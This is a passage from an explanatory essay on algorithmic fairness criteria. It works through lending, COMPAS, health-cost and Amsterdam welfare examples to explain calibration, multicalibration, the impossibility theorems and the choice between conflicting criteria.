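Error rates are reliable only if the recorded outcomes are accurate. COMPAS's critics and defenders both used arrests as a proxy for crimes. But minorities who commit drug offences in the United States are substantially more likely to be arrested than white people who commit the same offences, according to research that Corbett-Davies and Goel cite.

For example, suppose that 50 of 100 defendants in each of two groups reoffend, and that a tool flags 40 of the reoffenders and 10 of the others in each group, so its true error rates are the same for both. Police catch every reoffender in group C but only half of those in group D, whether or not the tool flagged them. In group D, 75 people are then recorded as not having reoffended, including 25 who did. The tool flagged 30 of those 75, so its recorded false positive rate is 40%, against 20% in group C. A developer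 who equalized the recorded rates would make the tool more lenient towards group D, which the police already treat more leniently. If Broward police caught a smaller share of white reoffenders than of Black ones, ProPublica's figures may have understated the true gap.

This problem is at least as bad for a single threshold, because a model trained on arrests will overestimate risk in the more heavily policed group. Corbett-Davies and Goel call it "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". Their partial remedy is to predict violent offences, for which the racial distribution of arrests roughly matches what victims and offenders report. They consider lending easier, since failure to pay is exactly what the lender wants to predict. That seems too optimistic, because the type of loan probably caused some of the Wells Fargo defaults.

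Outcomes may also be missing altogether. A lender does not find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can calculate precision from its own records but not the true or false positive rate. Looking only at approved applicants does not help, because both rates are then 100% in every group. Records of past loans can also mislead a lender testing a new model. If a previous loan officer accepted only the safest applicants from group B, the records will make the whole group look safer than it is.

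Courts have a similar problem, since a defendant in jail has little chance to reoffend. ProPublica dealt with it by counting two years spent outside custody. Corbett-Davies and Goel think this is reasonable, although time in jail may make someone more likely to offend.

The decision can also change the outcome, as when a university admits a student who could not otherwise have earned a degree. The revised version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) discusses a criterion for such cases called counterfactual equalized odds. It requires admission rates to be equal across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. This is a better definition, but it makes the missing data more obvious, because nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have graduated.

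Researchers can estimate some of these outcomes when human decisions are inconsistent. For example, they can use the records of people released by a lenient judge to estimate what similar people detained by a stricter judge would have done if released. A lender could get more direct evidence by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, but some of them would default, which would lose the lender money and damage their credit.

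## Calibration and predictive parity, in groups and subgroups

Equalized odds compares people who have the same true outcome, but a lender making a decision knows only the score, not the outcome. Calibration, sufficiency and predictive parity therefore compare people who have the same score or decision, and require the outcome to be equally likely in every group.

For a score S, calibration within groups requires

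P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and every group a.

Of the applicants in group A with a score of 70%, 70% repay, and the same goes for group B. Sufficiency requires only that the two groups match:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b), for every score s.

If people with a score of 70% repay 60% of the time in both groups, the score satisfies sufficiency but is not calibrated. Relabelling 70% as 60% would calibrate it. A 1-to-10 scale like COMPAS's can satisfy sufficiency even though its numbers are not probabilities.

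Predictive parity is about decisions. It requires equal precision:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b).

Sufficiency for a yes-or-no decision requires this and also an equal share of repayers among the people refused. (Some authors use "predictive parity" for both conditions together.)

The lender in the loan example meets neither condition. Its precision is 85.7% in group A and 63.2% in group B. Of the people it refused, 27.3% (12/44) in group A would have repaid, compared with 9.7% (6/62) in group B. COMPAS had the opposite pattern. Its error rates were unequal, but its developer could defend it because its precision was similar across groups.

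### From calibrated scores to decisions

A lender can have a perfectly calibrated score, use one threshold for everybody and still violate predictive parity. Suppose the score takes three values.

| Score | Group A: applicants, repayers | Group B: applicants, repayers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40, 36 | 10, 9 |
| 70% | 30, 21 | 20, 14 |
| 10% | 30, 3 | 70, 7 |

The base rates are again 60% and 30%. If the lender approves everyone with a score above 50%, its precision is 57/70 (81.4%) in group A and 23/30 (76.7%) in group B. This gap is also due to infra-marginality, since most of the people approved in group A have a score of 90%, while most of those approved in group B have a score of 70%.

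Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, show how to find the most accurate decisions that satisfy sufficiency. For each group, they work out which combinations of precision and share of repayers among the refused a decision rule could achieve, then search the combinations that every group can achieve. In this example, the best rule also approves 5 of group A's 30 lowest scorers, chosen at random. Group A's precision falls to 57.5/75, or 76.7%, and 10% of the people refused in each group would have repaid. Most of the five extra loans will go bad, which lowers accuracy from 85% to 83%, and group B gains nothing.

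The same method can hurt the group with the lower precision. On American credit scores, Benger and Ligett found that the most accurate unconstrained rule had a precision of 91% for white people and 79% for Black people. The best rule that satisfied sufficiency had a precision of 91% for both, and accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.8%. But a lender can raise precision for Black applicants in this way only by approving fewer of them. The share of refused Black applicants who would have repaid rose from 13% to 23%. On Californian income data, with sex as the sensitive attribute, accuracy fell by only about 0.2 percentage points. With many groups, there may be no pair of values that all of them can achieve.

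So predictive parity is a doubtful target for decisions, even if calibration is a sensible requirement for the score behind them.

### Calibration as a by-product of training

Developers often get approximate calibration without trying. Suppose a model gives 100 people in group B a score of 60%, and 50 of them repay. The average squared error is 0.26. Lowering the score to 50% would reduce the error to 0.25, so ordinary training tends to do this, provided the model's inputs distinguish these people from others.

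*The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) proves a general version of this. A model's excess loss, ε, is its average loss minus that of the best possible score, which uses every available field and the person's group. If the loss is squared error, the model's calibration gap, averaged over everyone, is at most 4√ε, so an excess loss of 0.0001 guarantees an average gap of at most 4 percentage points. For a single group that makes up a share p of the population, the limit is 2√(ε/p). With the same excess loss, the limit for a group of 1% is 20 points, so the guarantee is weak for small groups.

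In experiments on census income data and the Broward County data, Liu and colleagues found that ordinary models came fairly close to calibration for many groupings, even when the score did not use group membership. This works when group membership can be inferred from other fields, but fails when it matters to the outcome and can't be inferred, as with the 40 applicants who had almost no credit record and so all got the same score. The lender caused that miscalibration by trying to achieve fairness through unawareness, and a good proxy for group membership would have prevented it.

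If ordinary training tends to produce calibration, then requiring calibration rules out few of the problems people worry about with ordinary training. Liu and colleagues draw roughly this conclusion.

### A lender that ignores what it could know

Suppose payment history divides group B's 100 applicants into 20 who each have a 90% chance of repaying and 80 who each have a 15% chance. The lender uses payment history in group A but ignores it in group B, where it gives everyone a score of 30%. Since 30 of the 100 repay, the score is calibrated. The lender then refuses them all, including the 20 with a 90% chance of repaying. Redlining can pass a calibration test in the same way if the score for a neighbourhood is its average repayment rate.

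Predictive parity does not help here because the lender has approved nobody in group B, so that group has no precision to compare. An auditor who could estimate true positive rates would see the problem, since the rate in group B is zero.

This can happen without the lender intending it. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) point out in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* that a learning algorithm that aims to maximise returns might concentrate on the groups with more to gain from and give everyone else the same low score.

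### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

Calibration also depends on which outcome the developer chose to predict. American health systems use commercial algorithms to pick patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one such algorithm at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their medical costs in the next. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

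The score was well calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. But it was badly calibrated for illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. This gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that Black patients' costs were lower partly because poverty made it harder to get care, and partly because of how the health system treated them and how much they trusted it.

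A simulation replaced the healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That often-quoted figure does not show what a better algorithm would achieve, because the swap used patients' actual illnesses, which no algorithm can predict perfectly. A more realistic comparison comes from new models that Obermeyer and colleagues trained on the same kind of data. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted chronic conditions. Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from choosing at random among patients with similar scores.

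An auditor who tested calibration only against cost would have cleared this algorithm. The developer had some reason to predict cost, since one aim of the programme was to save money, but the hospital was using predicted cost to judge who needed care.

### Fairness gerrymandering

The lender that ignored payment history passed the audit because the auditor tested group B only as a whole. Testing a few broad groups can also miss unequal treatment of people who belong to two of them. Suppose a lender approves half of its 200 applicants.

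| Approved ÷ applicants | Race X | Race Y | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40/50 = 80% | 10/50 = 20% | 50/100 = 50% |
| Women | 10/50 = 20% | 40/50 = 80% | 50/100 = 50% |
| **Both sexes** | 50/100 = 50% | 50/100 = 50% | 100/200 = 50% |

A lender can satisfy demographic parity exactly for sex and for race even if women of race X are only a quarter as likely to get a loan as men of race X. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), Kearns and colleagues called this problem fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour one party, though it can arise without bad intent. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes 2019 experiments in which common methods, including reweighing and post-processing, often equalized outcomes for single attributes but left substantial gaps between subgroups defined by combinations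 of attributes.

With two yes-or-no attributes, an auditor can check all four cells, but the number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Ten attributes give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible subgroups, because a subgroup can require "yes", require "no" or ignore each attribute. Twenty give about 3.5 billion. Most will be tiny, and many will show large gaps by chance.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* treats the search as a prediction problem, in which the auditor looks for a simple rule that predicts the lender's decisions better than the overall approval rate would. In the table, guessing that the lender approves men and refuses women is right half the time. Guessing that it approves men of race X and women of race Y, and refuses everyone else, is right 80% of the time, so this rule identifies people the lender favours.

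Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing a family of subgroups is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that does somewhat better than chance even if no rule in the family fits the data well. No known fast method always works, but standard learning algorithms often do well in practice. To train a fair classifier, the researchers set up a game in which a learner proposes a classifier and an auditor finds the subgroup it treats most unequally. The learner adjusts, and the process repeats. If both players can solve their prediction problems, the game converges on the most accurate mixture of classifiers that treats all the subgroups nearly equally.

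### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues applied the same idea to calibration. A score is multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated in every group in some large family, such as all groups that can be defined with four fields. The groups can overlap, and their definitions need not include a sensitive attribute. For a tolerance α, "approximately calibrated" means that after setting aside at most a share α of each group, the remaining people with score v have an average true probability within α of v.

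The method for achieving this is a loop:

1. Start with any scores, for example 50% for everyone.
2. For each group in the family and each narrow range of scores, compare the average score with the share of people who had the outcome.
3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, shift the scores of those people by the difference.
4. Repeat until no group and score range has a large enough gap.

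The lender gave everyone in group B a score of 30%. If the family of subgroups includes people in group B with a good payment history, the audit finds that these 20 people have a repayment rate of 90% and raises their scores by 60 points. The other 80 still have a score of 30% but a repayment rate of 15%, so the next pass lowers their scores by 15 points.

Each correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities. In this example, the sum of squared differences from those probabilities starts at 9. The first correction reduces it by 20 × 0.6², or 7.2, and the second removes the remaining 1.8. The loop must end because every correction reduces the sum by at least a fixed amount and the sum cannot fall below zero. Because the corrections move the scores toward the true probabilities, multicalibration reduces accuracy very little, at least in theory, whereas equalized odds can reduce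 it a lot.

However, the loop needs a lot of data. Under the bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved, adding groups to the family requires few extra cases, but halving the tolerance requires about 45 times as many cases, and halving the size of the smallest group requires nearly three times as many. The running time grows in proportion to the number of groups, unless the family has a structure that makes the search easier. In general, the search is as hard as the one for gerrymandered subgroups.

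Multicalibration also cannot correct the outcome itself. A multicalibrated prediction of medical cost would still have understated how ill Black patients were.

### Is it better than a well-trained model?

On tabular data, multicalibration algorithms often bring only a small improvement. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran such algorithms more than 40,000 times on five datasets, with 10 to 20 groups in each, and measured calibration error in the group where it was largest. Models that were already well calibrated overall, such as neural networks and random forests, were usually close to multicalibrated too, much as Liu and colleagues' theorem would suggest. The algorithms reduced these models' error by about one percentage point at most on four of the datasets, and by 3 to 7 points on the fifth, a set of mortgage applications.

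Models with poor calibration improved much more, but isotonic regression, a simpler method, often did nearly as well. It adjusts scores to match observed outcomes while preserving their order, and it ignores groups. On a dataset of medical visits, the original multicalibration algorithm reduced the worst group's error for one simple classifier from 0.29 to 0.10, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.12. Hansen and colleagues found larger benefits for classifiers of images and text, where the error sometimes fell by half or more.

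Newer algorithms seem to do better. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta uses on hundreds of models. The developer names the fields to protect, and the method searches for miscalibrated groups automatically. On 11 public datasets, it reduced multicalibration error by an average of 56% across a very large set of groups, compared with 1.4% for the original algorithm. Across a short list of named groups, the reductions were 54% and 36%, respectively.

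These reductions probably overstate the benefit for someone who already has a good model. The baseline was logistic regression, a simple method that can easily miss how fields combine. The error measure also reflects the strength of the evidence for miscalibration rather than the size of the gap, so a tiny gap can count as a large error in a dataset of three million people. Meta's live tests used stronger models, and the new method beat Platt scaling, an older recalibration method, on 24 of the 27 models. But Meta compared predictive performance in those tests and did not report whether gaps between groups had narrowed.

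Other recent results are similarly mixed. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports that post-processing generally reduces multicalibration error further, but that some models leave little room for improvement. Simple recalibration can also increase the error. In one test on US census data about laptop computers, *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) found that isotonic regression reduced a measure of multicalibration error from 0.047 to 0.032, while Platt scaling increased it to 0.41.

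A developer who has a flexible, well-trained model should therefore measure calibration in the subgroups that matter before trying to correct it. Correction usually requires holding back data that could have trained the model, and in one of Hansen and colleagues' tests on the mortgage data this reduced accuracy by about 2%. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) explores whether developers could use cheaper, imperfect labels for this step. In its simulations, the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many cases, which a small subgroup may not have.

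## Why the group criteria conflict when base rates differ

The lender in the loan example has equal error rates and unequal precision, while COMPAS had similar precision and unequal error rates. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that a single equation links precision and error rates.

Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write PPV (positive predictive value) for precision, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. The group has TPR × p × N true positives and FPR × (1 − p) × N false positives. By the definition of precision, there are also (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive. Therefore

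FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

For group A, this gives a false positive rate of 1.5 × 1/6 × 0.8 = 0.2, and for group B it gives 3/7 × 7/12 × 0.8 = 0.2. Now suppose the lender raises its precision in group B to match group A's 85.7% while still approving 24 of the 30 repayers. It can then approve only 4 of group B's defaulters instead of 14, so group B's false positive rate falls from 20% to 5.7% while group A's stays at 20%.

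Group A's false positive rate is 3.5 times group B's, which is the ratio between the two groups' values of p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate. With these base rates, the false positive rates differ by this factor whenever the groups have equal precision and equal true positive rates, however good or bad the model is.

The one exception is a lender that approves no defaulters. If it approves 80% of the repayers in each group, both groups have 100% precision and a false positive rate of zero, so precision and both error rates match even though the lender misses some repayers. Sufficiency still fails because it also requires refused applicants to be equally likely to repay in both groups. Here, 23% (12/52) of those refused in group A would have repaid, compared with 8% (6/76) in group B.

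### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

- calibration within groups
- balance for the positive class, which means that people who have the outcome get the same average score in each group
- balance for the negative class, which means the same for people who do not have it

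Balance is weaker than separation because it only requires the averages to match. Even so, a score can meet all three conditions only if the data allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates. If the base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three, although such a score is useless.

The proof is short enough to run on the loan example. Let x be the average score of defaulters and y the average score of repayers, which balance requires to be the same in both groups. Calibration makes the total of all scores in a group equal to its number of repayers, so

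40x + 60y = 60 in group A, and

70x + 30y = 30 in group B.

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every defaulter scores 0% and every repayer scores 100%. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be equivalent and have many solutions. The proof does not depend on how the lender arrived at the scores, so the theorem applies to a loan officer's hunches as much as to a model's predictions.

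The three-value score from the section on calibration is calibrated in both groups, but repayers' scores average 79% in group A and 62% in group B, because far fewer of group B's repayers have the records that get a score of 90%. Defaulters' scores average 32% in group A and 16% in group B.

Perfect prediction is rarely achievable. Than (2026) proves in *No-Free-Fairness* that even where it is possible in principle, no learning method can guarantee similar error rates across groups from a limited sample.

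The theorem still allows a lender to use a calibrated score and make decisions with equal error rates, as *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) points out. The lender can calibrate the score and then choose group-specific thresholds, as Hardt and colleagues do. The score then satisfies sufficiency and the decisions satisfy separation, but neither the score nor the decisions satisfy both criteria.

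### Independence, separation and sufficiency in pairs

Every pair of the three general conditions conflicts in a similar way. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves the following for groups with different base rates.

| Conditions required together | Scores that satisfy them |
|---|---|
| Independence and separation | Only scores unrelated to the outcome |
| Separation and sufficiency | Only perfect predictions |
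| Independence and sufficiency | None |

For yes-or-no decisions, independence and separation are the easiest pair to check. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both error rates are the same in each group, subtracting one selection rate from the other leaves

gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (TPR − FPR).

In the loan example, this is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, the 18-point gap that made the lender fail demographic parity. The gap disappears only if TPR equals FPR, which means the lender approves defaulters at the same rate as repayers.

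Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, recommend comparing base rates before relying on demographic parity, which many legal and professional frameworks use. That seems sensible, but an auditor who chose parity because the recorded outcomes were untrustworthy will also distrust base rates calculated from them.

Independence and sufficiency conflict because a group's calibrated scores average to its base rate, so two groups with different base rates cannot have the same distribution of scores.

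### An accounting identity

These theorems concern exact equality. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, work out how large the violations must be in total. They assume only that the score is globally calibrated, meaning calibrated for everyone taken together, and not necessarily within each group. For a yes-or-no outcome,

net miscalibration + net imbalance = mean squared error × gap in group share.

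Miscalibration is the difference between the two groups' repayment rates among people with the same score, and imbalance is the difference between their average scores among people with the same outcome. Each difference gets more weight when many people have that score or outcome and both groups are well represented among them. The gap in group share is group A's share of the repayers minus its share of the defaulters. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

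The lender's approvals and refusals can be converted into a globally calibrated score. Of the 94 people it approved, 72 would repay, so each gets a score of 0.766. Of the 106 it refused, 18 would repay, so each gets 0.170. The mean squared error of these scores is 0.159. Group A makes up 66.7% of repayers and 36.4% of defaulters, a gap of 0.303, so the budget is 0.159 × 0.303, or 0.048.

Because the error rates are equal, there is no imbalance, so the whole budget must be miscalibration. The repayment rates of approved applicants differ between the groups by 22.6 percentage points, which contributes 0.0255 after weighting. Those of refused applicants differ by 17.6 points, which contributes 0.0226. The three-value score, by contrast, has a budget of 0.036, all of it imbalance.

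If a developer changes a model without changing its mean squared error, any reduction in net imbalance must therefore be offset by more miscalibration. Elzayn and Goldin tested methods from two fairness toolkits on the COMPAS data and found that reducing one kind of violation tended to increase another. The methods also made the predictions less accurate, so the total violation increased.

They conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements. This is true of the net total, but violations in opposite directions can cancel out in that total. Suppose the lender becomes much more lenient in group B and approves 28 of its repayers and 35 of its defaulters. The error rates favour group B, but its approved borrowers repay much less often than group A's. Miscalibration is 0.083 and imbalance is −0.024, for a net total of 0.059. The budget is therefore only a lower limit on the size of the violations,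 and a more accurate model can still have large ones.

The conflict also depends on the outcome being yes or no. Suppose the outcome is the share of a loan that someone repays, spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the model can predict only whether that share will be above half. It gives everyone a score of 25% or 75%. Group A makes up 10% of the people who repay less than half and 90% of those who repay more, and within each of these ranges group membership is unrelated to the share repaid. Group A then repays 70% on average and group B 30%, yet the score is calibrated in both groups, and people who repay the same share always get the same score. Elzayn and Goldin constructed this case, which real data are unlikely to match, to show that the impossibility does not automatically extend to numerical outcomes.

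### Nearly equal rates

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which a score that comes close enough to meeting all three conditions must be nearly perfect, or the base rates must be nearly equal. People can still disagree about what counts as close. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) point out that practitioners seldom need exact equality and may be satisfied with gaps of a few percentage points.

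They counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and precision that two groups could have if each rate could differ between the groups by up to 5 percentage points. There were many when the base rates were less than 20 points apart, and more when precision was higher. They then ran an optimisation program on five real datasets, including Ukrainian exam results and Taiwanese loans. For each of 32 pairings of an outcome with a sensitive attribute, the program searched for a set of people to select that kept the gaps in all three rates small, with precision capped at 70%. It failed at every selection size for only three pairings. One of these was from a German exam, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones.

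The program knew everyone's true outcome when it chose whom to select, so this result is less encouraging than it sounds. Bell and colleagues show that acceptable selections exist, but they do not show how a model could find them.

Some of the success may also come from selecting few people. Suppose our lender approves only 12 repayers and 2 defaulters in group A, and 6 repayers and 1 defaulter in group B. Both groups have a precision of 85.7% and a true positive rate of 20%, while the false positive rate is 5% in group A and 1.4% in group B. The groups differ by less than 5 percentage points on all three measures, but group A's false positive rate is still 3.5 times group B's, so an auditor who compared ratios would see no improvement.

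A lender that wants to keep approving 80% of repayers needs a much better model. If the model's precision were 93% in group A and 88% in group B, the false positive rates would be 9% and 5%, a difference within the margin. The lender would then approve about 7 defaulters across both groups, compared with 22 now.

Smola and Smola give a similar limit for independence and separation. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates must be at least the gap in base rates times TPR − FPR in either group. Our lender is exactly at this limit, with a gap of 18 points in selection rates and none in error rates. If it cut the selection gap to 5 points without lowering TPR − FPR in either group, at least one error rate would have to differ between the groups by 13 points or more.

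### The Pokémon theorem

Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of criteria can settle whether a model is fair.

Each criterion in their theorem compares the average of some function across two groups. For demographic parity, the function is 1 for people the model approves and 0 for everyone else. The theorem assumes that the two groups' data have different distributions, and that the functions come from a family rich enough to distinguish any two distributions. If the groups' averages match for every function on a finite list, the family contains another function whose averages differ, even if base rates are equal.

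Suppose everyone in group A earns $50,000, while half of group B earns $30,000 and half earns $70,000. The groups have the same average income, but half of group B earns more than $60,000 and no one in group A does. For any finite list of such comparisons, two groups can match on all of them and still differ in some other way.

"Unfairness" here means a difference between the groups' data. A test can fail without involving the lender's decisions at all. In this example, the groups' incomes would differ whatever the lender did, and few people would call a lender unfair for that reason alone. Ordinary audits can still work despite the theorem, since two comparisons are enough to establish that yes-or-no decisions satisfy equalized odds. Smola and Smola accept that a limited family of criteria can be checked completely. Their framework does not cover individual or causal criteria.

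They also show that the largest possible remaining difference shrinks as the list of tests grows, provided the tests are well chosen. On the COMPAS data, it was too small to measure after two tests, although these were abstract functions of the data, not familiar fairness criteria. Passing a list of tests establishes only what those tests measure.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had to choose between conflicting criteria when it built Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city began designing the model in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

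Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for the original version. Here the positive outcome is an application worth investigating, so a false positive is a needless investigation.

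| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate (1 − precision) | wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ applicants not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model appears biased against non-Dutch applicants on three of the measures, and against Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate. The city chose to equalize the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency.

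The false positive share is the fraction of all applicants in a group who are wrongly flagged, while the false positive rate is the fraction of applicants who had done nothing wrong but are flagged anyway. The figures in the table imply base rates of 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones, so a smaller fraction of the non-Dutch group could be wrongly flagged. Even if the shares were equal, non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong would therefore be about 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong. The base rates are doubtful, since the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

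Tests in 2022 also showed that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city responded by reweighting the training data. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for applications not worth investigating. This nearly equalized the false positive shares of the two nationality groups, but the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

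The city ran a live pilot in mid-2023 with nearly 1,600 applications. Smart Check flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The bias had also reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more likely than men. In November 2023 the city abandoned the project, which had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

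The city went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they too wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Its entry *Researchworthiness* in the national algorithm register still lists more equal treatment as one of the model's advantages.

The impossibility theorems do not explain the reversal, because a model can meet any fairness criterion on one set of applications and fail it on the next. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, partly because more than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. That could explain why the model flagged too many applications, but the cause of the reversed bias is unclear. Some of it may have been chance, since the pilot was so small.

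Lighthouse Reports also calls the trade-off between criteria "mathematically guaranteed". It claims that when base rates differ, reducing bias in the false positive rate will always increase it in the false discovery rate, the selection rate or both. The theorems show only that the gaps between groups cannot all be zero, which does not rule out shrinking all of them at once.

The city's figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had cancelled half of the original model's flags in each group at random. The gap in false positive rates would have fallen from 18 points to 9, and the gap in selection rates from 18.5 to about 9, while the false discovery rates would not have changed. This would have been a poor way to run the system, because it would have missed many more applications worth investigating. A better model could have narrowed the gaps without missing more of these applications.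 A perfect model would have had no gap in false positive or false discovery rates, and a gap of about 13 points in selection rates.

The reporters are right that the false discovery gap widened in Amsterdam. This kind of trade-off is likely when a developer shifts errors from one group to another without improving the predictions, and reweighting can usually do no more than that.

### Which criterion should give way?

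One response to the conflict is to argue that most of the criteria are not requirements of fairness, as the philosopher Brian Hedden did in 2021 with a thought experiment. Everyone receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and goes into one of two rooms. An algorithm reads each label, reports the chance as a score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. No algorithm could predict the flips better, and this one does not use the room assignments, so it seems perfectly fair to the people in both rooms.

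Suppose everyone in two rooms flips a coin once. In room A, 15 people have coins with a 60% chance of heads and 5 have coins with a 20% chance. In room B, 10 people have coins with an 80% chance and 10 have coins with a 20% chance. We expect 10 heads from the 20 people in each room, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 15/20 = 75% | 10/20 = 50% |
| True positive rate | 9/10 = 90% | 8/10 = 80% |
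| False positive rate | 6/10 = 60% | 2/10 = 20% |
| Precision | 9/15 = 60% | 8/10 = 80% |

The algorithm violates demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, but its scores are calibrated in both rooms. The example shows infra-marginality again, without the disputed assumptions about data and harm. Hedden concludes that of the statistical criteria, only calibration within groups could be a necessary condition of fairness. Violations of the others may still be useful evidence that something is wrong.

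*People Are Not Coins*, a reply to Hedden, accepts in its summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that the criteria are not necessary for every automated system. But it argues that Hedden's argument does not apply to most systems in use today, and that the criteria might be necessary for some of the most common ones. A coin's chance of heads is a property of that coin, whereas an applicant's credit score depends on how other people with similar records behaved. The developer also chooses which records to use, and those may be less informative about one group.

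Others think Hedden gives calibration too much weight. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that we do not regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias in itself, and that we should judge algorithms by the same standard. It is also hard to say which groups the requirement should cover, because everyone belongs to many groups and only a perfect predictor is calibrated in all of them.

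I find Hedden's argument convincing against treating equal error rates as a universal requirement.

 It gives much less help to a city or lender that has to choose a criterion for a particular system.

Dai and Xiao (2025) argue in *Embracing Contradiction* for keeping the conflicting measures, because each represents a different moral view and dropping one leaves the people who hold it unrepresented. Reporting several measures is good practice, and in Amsterdam it would have exposed the widening gap in false discovery rates. But the city still had to decide whom to investigate, and no set of decisions could have equalized every measure.

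A more practical approach is to ask who suffers from each kind of error. Chouldechova shows that, among people who have done nothing wrong, the gap between groups in the average penalty is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the size of the penalty. For these people, the false positive rate matters more than the false discovery rate. If each investigation in Amsterdam delayed an applicant's money by four weeks, the original model would have delayed payments to blameless non-Dutch applicants by an average of five days more than payments to blameless Dutch ones.

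Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, asked the city in March 2022 to stop the experiment rather than spread its errors more evenly. It argued that the algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, asked why the city did not instead look for people who were entitled to benefits and had not applied, the Pulitzer Center reports. In such a system, a false positive might mean an unnecessary letter, but a false negative would leave someone without money they were owed, so the city would have good reason to compare true positive rates first.

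## Individual fairness and counterfactual fairness

The group criteria do not guarantee fair treatment for any particular applicant. A lender can have equal error rates across groups and still refuse one applicant while approving another with an almost identical record. Individual fairness addresses this problem by requiring that similar people receive similar treatment, under a stated measure of similarity.

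Dwork and colleagues gave the idea a formal definition in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Their classifier, M, gives each person x a probability of each possible outcome, written M(x). A metric, d, gives the distance between any two people for the task at hand, from 0 for people who are alike to 1 for people who are entirely different. The classifier is individually fair if, for every pair of people x and y,

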